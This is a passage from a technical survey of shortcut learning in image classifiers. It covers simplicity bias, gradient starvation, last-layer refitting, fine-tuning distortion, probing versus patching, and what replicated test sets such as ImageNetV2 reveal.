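where $\|w_{\min}\|$ and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ are the lengths of the core weights needed for the exceptions and for all images. If the ratio is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct answer with a score of 1 into a wrong one.

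The researchers use the same geometry to explain failures of real networks. When they added a line to CIFAR-10 images whose colour correlated with the class only during training, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10 points once the correlation no longer held. In another test, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were greenish. Checking whether a visible cue correlated with the label would not have predicted this failure.

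### Simplicity bias

In the examples so far, the core feature was harder for a linear model to use than the shortcut only because of its scale. In photographs, the kind of bird is usually a more complicated function of the pixels than the colour of the background. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this difference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. One piece is enough if positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs more if the classes alternate in several bands.

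Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions that fit the data. Shah and colleagues found that it could be extreme. They trained four standard image networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. All four networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, but randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the four scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn. In a synthetic version with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly, a network again used only the simple one.

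The cues in these results predicted equally well, or nearly so. In a further experiment, the simple feature could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was perfect. Fully connected networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with the simple feature as well reached 98.4–99.9% on the training data but only about 95% on test data, and randomising the complex features showed that these networks did not use them. The simple feature can't explain training accuracy above 95%, so the networks must have memorised most of the exceptions.

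The same bias can make networks easier to attack. An attacker would have to change many features to fool a classifier that combined them all, but only one to fool a classifier that relies on a single feature. For a network trained on the digit-and-photograph images, 99.3% of a perturbation that worked across images fell on the digit. Unlike the faint patterns in the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the digit is an ordinary, visible feature that is fragile because the network relies on it alone.

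Shah and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns to rely on the simple feature in one artificial task. They also claim that shortcuts in photographs are usually the simple features, but this is a hypothesis. They measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature, and nobody can count those pieces for a concept like "waterbird" in photographs.

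### Gradient starvation

The two-weight model suggests why a network might stop learning other features once it has a simple one. When the shortcut gives an image a score of 5, that image's pull $g$ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so it changes the core weight about 75 times more slowly than at the start. This is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones.

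*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

Strengthening one feature makes the trained network respond less to the other. The paper proves this for two features of different strength whose learning interacts, using an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters. In a two-dimensional demonstration, shifting the data slightly allowed a straight line to separate the classes by a narrow margin. A network with 500 hidden units then ignored the second dimension, which it had used before the shift.

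The paper's experiment on coloured handwritten digits is less relevant to this question than it looks, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The researchers had randomly changed a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images. A network scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on test images where the colour correlation was reversed.

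The CelebA experiment is a fairer test, because hair colour itself determines the label. A ResNet-50 averaged 94.6% accuracy but only 40.4% on the worst group. The researchers then added a penalty that discourages very large output scores, which should keep easy images influencing training. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2% and the average fell to 91.6%. That supports the proposed mechanism, although they had to tune four settings to achieve it.

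### Predictive cues and available ones

"Strong" in this account can mean that a feature predicts the label well or that a network picks it up easily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature may be more available because it has a large scale, covers many pixels or needs little computation to recover.

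One study measured shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier, since even a good classifier should use the shortcut to some extent when both cues are imperfect. In its synthetic data, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When the shortcut's scale was 64 times that of the core feature, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper networks than in shallow ones.

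The researchers then made images containing a circle and a square, whose colours served as the two cues. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less well. They found a similar pattern in the Waterbirds dataset. Changing how reliably the background predicted the label affected networks far more than it would affect the best possible classifier. Networks recognised birds on mismatched backgrounds better when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. A background may therefore have an advantage simply because it fills much of the picture.

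Their theory covers very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2,$$

where $a$ is a feature's scale and $\mu$ is the distance of each class from the boundary, in standard deviations. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, $\mu$ is 1.28 and 1.04. The weaker cue should therefore win once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which could be very small.

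*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that a shortcut's availability is hard to separate in practice from its correlation with the label. The paper's measure of availability rose when that correlation rose. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. In Waterbirds, the large number of landbirds acted as an additional shortcut.

### Where the explanations disagree

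In all these accounts, a cue reduces most of the error before the core feature has much influence. They differ on whether the cue must be simpler than the core feature and on what happens afterwards.

Studies conflict most clearly on linear models, which Hermann and colleagues found nearly unbiased and Puli and colleagues found strongly biased. The difference probably comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' data the classes overlap, so no linear model can fit every example, and one set of weights gives the lowest loss. Rescaling a feature changes its weight but not the model's predictions. In Puli and colleagues' data many sets of weights fit every example, and a preference for small weights favours the large-scale shortcut. Nonlinearity therefore increases the bias in some settings but is not necessary for it. The shortcut doesn't have to be simpler than the core features either,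 since Nagarajan and colleagues produced the failure with core features that a linear model could use perfectly.

The accounts also imply different effects of longer training. If the cause is a statistical skew, more training should slowly reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. If the model has memorised the exceptions, or if the max-margin solution itself uses the shortcut, there may be nothing left to push the model away from it.

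*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that suppression can occur without memorisation. The label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts it alone, while a third input is a simple shortcut. Training uses fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot fit a fixed set of exceptions. The shortcut grows exponentially at first. High confidence on the ordinary examples then slows all further learning, much as gradient starvation predicts. Accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even with enough data to learn the core rule if the shortcut were absent. This result requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually also learns the core rule, in a separate group of neurons, while retaining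 the shortcut.

Several kinds of theory now support the claim that shortcuts have an advantage early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for a simplified model of wide networks. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* derives it from the fact that networks first learn features that explain more of the variation in the data.

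It is less clear which features training favours in the long run. According to the game-theory account, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. In the XOR proof, however, the model learns the shortcut even when trained on random batches. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is about which solution remains stable under random fluctuations, and the second is about a limited number of training steps on data with very few exceptions to the shortcut. But they do mean that random batches cannot be relied on to remove a shortcut.

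*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats feature choice as a problem of finding the shortest description of the data. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and a bird rule takes 1,000. If the background rule is wrong 5% of the time, recording its exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per image. The background rule then gives the shorter total description up to about 3,100 images, beyond which the bird rule does. These figures are illustrative, but the paper reports that its version of the theory accurately predicted how models behaved on changed data in partly synthetic tests. On this view, more images from the same skewed source can help if they include exceptions to the background rule.

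### The case for simple rules

A preference for simple rules may also be one reason neural networks work at all. Large networks can fit random labels, so fitting the training set does not explain why they do well on new images. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is one of several papers that attribute their success to a built-in preference for simple functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of this preference by letting an algorithm search for better activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network that largely determine the preference. On several non-image tasks, the search found functions that favoured more complex solutions and worked better, but on image tasks the best functions were nearly identical to the standard ones. Removing the preference altogether would therefore probably make image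 classifiers worse, though *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that its role varies between types of image task.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models. Newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, and nobody has proved that this is linked to generalisation. Shah and colleagues obtained 95% accuracy in an experiment where 100% was possible, which shows that a preference for simplicity can reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

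The bias towards a simple cue helps only if the cue keeps working. *Gradient Starvation* gives the example of a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows does perfectly on the book but fails on a real board, which has no arrows. If every future position also had an arrow, ignoring everything else would keep the network from learning accidental details of the games. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on new data from the training distribution, just as relying on the ink marks around skin lesions can.

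## Can a model represent the right concept and still fail in a new setting?

A model can represent the right concept and still fail in a new setting, either because a shortcut influences its prediction more than the concept does, or because its representation of the concept works only under the conditions that training covered. Researchers test for these two failures differently.

### Refitting only the last layer

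Everything in a classifier before its last layer is its feature extractor $e$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of features $e(x)$. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the fault lies in the weights by replacing only the final layer. Their procedure, called deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training set.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the final layer.
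3. Take held-out images with known backgrounds, keep every image from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each other group. In this balanced set, the background says nothing about the bird.
4. Compute $e(x)$ for these images and fit a new linear classifier to the results. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights lets the classifier drop irrelevant features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

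In the earlier example of a gull in front of bamboo, the gull's shape adds 2 to the evidence for "waterbird" and the bamboo subtracts 3. In the balanced set, bamboo appears behind waterbirds as often as behind landbirds, so a large weight on it only causes errors. If refitting cuts that weight to a tenth, the total rises from −1 to +1.7 and the model classifies the gull correctly. This additive picture is fairly accurate for Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

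The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 before and after refitting. The average counts each group by its share of the training set.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Last layer refitted | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Both rows use the same feature extractor, so it already had the features needed to recognise the rare groups. The average fell because the shortcut helps classify images that resemble the training set.

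The effect does not depend on the ImageNet pretraining that both networks had. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to its features could still identify the bottom object with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, a classifier fitted to the network's features was nearly as accurate as one fitted to the features of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even for the photographs. A few exceptions to the shortcut may therefore be enough for a network to encode the concept.

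Refitting does less to reduce the tendency of ImageNet networks to classify objects by texture. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Much of this bias must therefore lie in the features.

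### Where good features come from

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to compare the features that different training methods produce. One method was group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy and ordinary training reached 68.8%. After the last layer was refitted, group DRO reached 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%, so nearly all of group DRO's advantage had come from better weights in that layer.

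Architecture and pretraining data mattered much more. Across 78 models trained on Waterbirds, those with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. A ResNet-50 trained from random parameters did poorly on this dataset. A stronger penalty on large parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues had found useful, mostly improved the last layer rather than the features. On CelebA, the network trained without this penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after.

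These results are weaker evidence about the effects of training on Waterbirds than they appear to be. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds images, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the feature extractor on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird, the same step raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features.

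Results are more mixed on datasets that look less like ImageNet. On satellite photographs of 62 kinds of land use and buildings, the best network still reached only 50.6% accuracy in its worst region after refitting, which means that many of the errors there had a cause other than badly chosen weights. On chest X-rays, where a drain in the chest often accompanies a collapsed lung, refitting rarely improved the network. Izmailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the last layer already weighted the features well.

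Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether ordinary training gives a network features that are sufficient for classifying images from sources it has never seen. They trained a ResNet-50 on several sources, froze its features, and fitted a linear classifier using images from both the training sources and a new one. They call this "cheating" because labelled images from the new source would not be available in practice. The classifier was roughly 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best methods of the time. Its accuracy was also close to that of a network trained in full on all the sources, although it was about 5 points lower on a few of them.

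Ordinary training on these sources added information that transfers to new sources, beyond what the network had learned from ImageNet. When Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the same cheating classifier to the network before this training, it did not reliably do well. The difficulty was finding the right weights without seeing the new sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that features can be sufficient in this sense without corresponding to any meaningful concept.

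In a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network, *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training guarantees useful core features only when they are less noisy than the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks form separate subnetworks for core and shortcut features, and that the shortcut's subnetwork remains even after the network has fully learned the core feature. Refitting the last layer can then shift weight between the subnetworks, but it doesn't remove the shortcut from the network.

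### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Engineers usually take a pretrained network, attach a new last layer with random weights, and train all the parameters, rather than only the new layer, on their own images. This is called fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can damage features that were already good.

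Their explanation uses a two-dimensional example. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature $f = ax_1 + bx_2$ with $a = b = 1$. The last layer multiplies $f$ by a weight $v$. In every training example $x_2 = 0$, so fitting the training data only requires $va = 1$.

If the feature is frozen, training finds $v = 1$, and the model is right everywhere. In fine-tuning, $v$ and $a$ change together, while $b$ stays at 1 because no training example involves $x_2$. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - a^2$ constant, so starting from $v = 0$, it stops at $v \approx 0.79$ and $a \approx 1.27$. Their product is 1, so the training error is zero. But for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the model returns 0.79 instead of 1. If $v$ started at 2, the model would return about 1.82. The error arises because the last layer adapted to a feature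 that changed for the training inputs but not for the others. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks, where fine-tuning has this problem throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it.

The example also suggests a fix. If training first finds $v = 1$ with the feature frozen and only then releases the other parameters, the error is already zero and nothing moves. Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten distribution shifts:

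| Procedure | Images like the training set | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest when the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning scored 55.5%, and training only the last layer scored 79.7%. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets designed to match the original data closely. It could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker.

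Measurements inside the networks only partly support the explanation. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is far smaller than in the toy example, where the unfamiliar direction does not change at all. Training the last layer first had a much clearer effect, reducing both movements to about 0.001.

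Rosenfeld and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the features, but they fitted the last layer with images from the new source. Kumar and colleagues did not, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A fine-tuned network can contain the information needed for new images even if its own last layer uses that information incorrectly. The two studies also used different pretrained networks.

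### Known properties at unseen values

In all these cases, better weights can recover the concept. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, looked for failures in the concept itself. They used four collections of images in which a few known factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, determine the whole picture. One collection contains real photographs of objects on a robotic finger. A model had to report the value of each factor, and the researchers divided the images in four ways:

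- In the random split, training and test images cover the same values.
- In the composition split, each value appears in training, but some combinations do not. A model might train on small hearts and large squares and then meet large hearts.
- In the interpolation split, the test images contain values that lie between those in training.
- In the extrapolation split, the test images contain values above any in training, such as larger objects.

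About 30% of the images went into training each time. Schott and colleagues scored each factor by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the factor}},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always giving the average value.

The study covered more than 2,000 models trained with 17 approaches, including standard image networks, networks pretrained on ImageNet, and methods meant to store each factor separately. On the robot photographs, all of them scored much lower on the splits that tested new combinations, in-between values and extrapolation than on the random split. Pretraining helped on average but did not close the gap. The main exception was a dataset of simple rooms, where models handled new combinations and in-between values fairly well but still failed to extrapolate. Most factors in that dataset are colours at fixed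 places in the picture, so a model can read a factor from one spot.

When the true value lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it. For example, if the training sizes were 1, 2 and 3 and the test object had size 5, a typical model would predict a size near 3. The models also made similar mistakes to one another. On three of the collections, their predictions for unseen values correlated with each other at 0.57 or more, and with the true values at −0.48 or less.

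When only one factor had a value outside its training range, the models still predicted the others almost as accurately as usual. For example, a model that misjudged the size of a large heart could still locate it. This suggests that the failure was specific to the factor outside its range and that the unfamiliar image didn't disrupt the whole network.

The composition split contains a shortcut because shape predicts size in the training images. Extrapolation is a cleaner test because a model can fail it without any misleading cue. Schott and colleagues also traced the problem to the features. When they used an ideal representation, with each factor already separate, the small network that reads out the factors scored at least 0.99 on the test images. The models tested were mostly small and trained on narrow collections, so the results do not transfer directly to networks trained on billions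 of varied photographs.

### Known attributes in new combinations

Concept bottleneck models make it easier to see whether a network recognises a concept, because they first predict a list of named attributes, such as "yellow crown" or "spotted belly", and then predict the species from that list. A user can inspect and correct the list. The standard models are trained on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and the source of the birds in Waterbirds. Their developers usually give every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. A model could therefore score well by recognising a blue jay and outputting the attributes of blue jays, without detecting the crown.

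*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach et al., 2025) is a test that separates the two strategies. It contains 38,400 generated images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators asked for such a bird tend to draw an ordinary blue jay, so the researchers generated two pictures at once, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that naturally has the new attribute. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step. In the early steps, the researchers averaged the noise estimates for the two pictures wherever they were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the jay. They then let the pictures diverge and kept only the jay.

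For each pairing of species and attribute, Bader and colleagues made 500 images and kept the 50 in which a separate vision-language model detected the new attribute most confidently. People then checked samples and rejected unreliable attributes and pairings, which left 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 pairings. The standard models cover 17 of the 32 attributes, and the table gives their results on those 17.

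| Model | Detects the new attribute | Reports the old attribute as gone | Same attributes on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, parts trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck model, parts trained together | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate network for each attribute | 0.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

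The first model's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 40.8%, and it still predicted the missing attribute in almost half of the images. A model would do this if it predicted the attributes of the species instead of those visible in the image. Accuracy was no better, at 32.8%, when each training photograph was labelled individually. People score low on ordinary photographs because the score measures how often labels for single photographs match those for the whole species, and the two often differ.

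Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is not very informative, because a model that answers "absent" most of the time will score near zero on new attributes and near 100% on old ones. The separate networks did this, so their 0.4% score is little evidence of what they recognise. Some of the drop may also come from the change from photographs to generated images. But Bader and colleagues had chosen species that another classifier identified perfectly in generated images, so the generated look did not hide the species.

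Six models trained to match images with captions also had to pick one attribute from a group, such as all the possible crown colours. The best, EVA-CLIP, was right 46.8% of the time, against 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The six models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of images, two to three times as often as chance. They clearly detect some of the new attributes, but the species' usual appearance still biases their answers.

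### What a linear probe proves

A linear probe can show that a network's activations contain information about a concept. Refitting the last layer on balanced data is a kind of probe, but the refitted layer is then used as the classifier. Its success shows that the network could base its answers on the bird, but it doesn't show how much the original last layer did so. Kirichenko and colleagues' other test gives evidence of that, because the unchanged network recognised birds on grey backgrounds.

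A probe can also learn something other than the concept it is named after. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, showed this for concept predictors, which learn from labels as probes do. They edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It did the same for two of these attributes even when the whole head was missing.

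They then trained networks on computer-generated scenes in which two shapes, a ring and a many-sided ball, tended to appear together. The networks recognised the ring equally well at every level of correlation, but their accuracy on the ball dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there were fewer training images. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy on scenes without that correlation was 99.5% for the ring and 43.1% for the ball. The output labelled "ball" had learned to detect the ring, which a test set with the same correlation would not have revealed.

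Balancing the data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with backgrounds, prevents a probe from scoring higher by using a known correlate, but it doesn't protect against correlates that nobody has labelled. A probe also needs a baseline from a network that wasn't trained on the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% from a network that had never trained on Waterbirds, and without that baseline, the same score would look like the result of training on it.

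Even when a probe reads the right concept, the network may not use that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity on one image into its run on another. If this moves the answer for the second image towards the answer for the first, the copied activity influences the answer. They used a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a white grid. The network has a set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. It produces its answer from one extra token.

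In one test, Huang and Chang used an image of a square and a rectangle and a second image with only the square. They copied the square's token from the first run into the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the square looks the same in both images. The token evidently carried information about the total, although probes could read the count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes also read the count from the extra token with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but that token began to control the answer only in the last layers.

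The pattern held for 20 pairs of very simple images, all tested on one network. Part of it follows from the design, because the shapes' tokens have no path to the output after the last layer. The result still shows that a probe score, high or low, does not establish whether a network uses a concept. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports the same mismatch between probe scores and use in a large vision-language model working on text.

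### Changing the cue instead of reading it

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows how changing the concept or the shortcut affects the model's answer. The most direct intervention is to edit the image, as Heidemann and colleagues did with the bill. But the edit can introduce a new cue. When Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out a digit that was either 0 or 1, they noted that the empty space might count as evidence for 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compares methods for explaining which concepts a model relies on, using models trained with varying amounts of an artificial shortcut. On both datasets, its own method, which hides concepts, tracked the models' growing reliance on the shortcut. None of three versions of a bottleneck fitted to an already trained network did so reliably.

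Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, combined image editing with patching to follow a shortcut through a network. They ran the same classifier on an image with a cue $q$, such as the water behind a bird, and on a matched image without it. At one layer $l$ at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched run. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

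$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

Here $z(x)$ is the score of the predicted class for the original image, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ is the score without the cue, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement. Suppose the score is 8 with the water and 5 without it. A replacement that lowers the score to 5.3 gives $W_l = 0.9$, and one that lowers it only to 7.8 gives about 0.07.

In early layers, replacing the activations undid most of the cue's effect. In later layers, the effect of the replacement dropped sharply and stayed low, which Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in. This happened for 86% to 93% of the cues they tested in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The difference between the two runs usually began to spread beyond the cue's original location before that point.

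The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", is easy to misread. Wang and Lu erased each cue at one location in a deep layer, after the network had already processed it, and the cue's influence persisted. The classifiers did respond when the cue was missing from the image itself, since Wang and Lu kept only cases where that lowered the score. Some of the persisting influence is unavoidable, because networks combine information from different parts of an image to classify it.

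The study also found that refitting the last layer corrected many answers but left much of the shortcut's influence in place. It scored this influence as 0 when the network gives the same answer as it would without the cue. On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, but the influence fell only from 0.89 to 0.61. On UrbanCars, where both the scene and a nearby object act as shortcuts for the type of car, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 66.2% and the influence fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Wang and Lu's correction, which rebuilds the activations at the cue's location before lock-in, reduced the influence to 0.14 and 0.17, but someone has to mark the cue in each image. They also warn that a cue may still have some effect after everything a linear probe can detect about it is removed, because the network can encode the cue nonlinearly or may already have used it in later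 steps.

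## What do test sets of new photographs reveal?

Hiding a cue or patching it out of a network works only if researchers have already identified the cue. Photographs gathered in a different way can expose cues that nobody thought of, because a model that relies on a cue becomes less accurate when the cue stops predicting the label. But accuracy can also fall because the objects are smaller or seen from odd angles, because the pictures are harder even for people, or because the labellers used a different definition of a class. The meaning of a fall in accuracy therefore depends on how the researchers chose the photographs.

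### Repeating the original collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the procedure behind ImageNet's validation images as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and asking crowd workers to pick out those that showed a given class. One of the best classifiers of the time scored 82.9% on the original images and 72.2% on the new ones, and most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points. On a new CIFAR-10 test set made in a similar way, models lost 3 to 15 points.

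Chance can't explain the ImageNet result, since 10,000 images are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about a point. Researchers had spent years tuning models on the same test images, but that probably doesn't explain the result either. If the tuning had only fitted models to those images, later models should have gained little on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

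Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how people had selected the images. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, and built three test sets from the same pool of photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
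| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Choosing less clear examples was enough to produce the fall in accuracy, and choosing clearer ones was enough to remove it.

The first set is the standard ImageNetV2. Its average selection frequency was close to the original images' 0.71, so it should have been about equally hard. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was harder. About ten workers saw each image, so the measured frequency was a rough estimate. Unlike ImageNet's images, the new candidates had not already passed a quality filter. A new candidate with a measured frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same frequency to be a mediocre picture that had scored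 too high by chance. In one version of the paper's simplified model, with $n$ workers per image, only a fraction $n/(n+4)$ of the matched set has the intended quality. For ten workers that is 71%, and the other 29% is no better than the unfiltered pool.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the average loss of accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. So about 70% of the original drop came from a difference in how recognisable the two sets of images were.

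The models may still rely on the wrong features. A picture can be hard for a network because a familiar cue is missing, and Recht and colleagues found that the new CIFAR-10 images hardest for the models were not significantly harder for people. But ImageNetV2 can't be used to identify the missing cue. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photo filters and unusual poses as possible reasons some images are harder.

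### Effective robustness

Accurate models usually do better on new photographs as well, so a high score on a new test set may reflect only a high score on the old one. Taori and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy expected on the new set from an ordinary model with accuracy $a$ on the old set. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line $\beta(a) = 1.11a - 20.2$, with accuracies in percent. The table applies this line to two real models and two invented ones.

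| Model | Old images | Predicted on new images | Actual on new images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | +0.3 |
| Invented model A | 76.0 | 64.2 | 71.2 | +7.0 |
| Invented model B | 84.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |

Model B is more accurate on both sets, but its new score is what its old score predicts. Model A scores 7 points higher than its old score predicts, so something other than its general accuracy must be raising its new score.

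A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on both the old and new images. Suppose it lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% on the old images and from 68.6% to 60% on the new ones. The line predicts 57.5% on the new images for a model with 70% on the old ones, so effective robustness is +2.5 points, even though accuracy on the new images fell by 8.6 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the new images relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both measures. In their video tests, adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the trend predicted but less accurate than ordinary networks. In 2020, none of the models they tested had large values of both measures.

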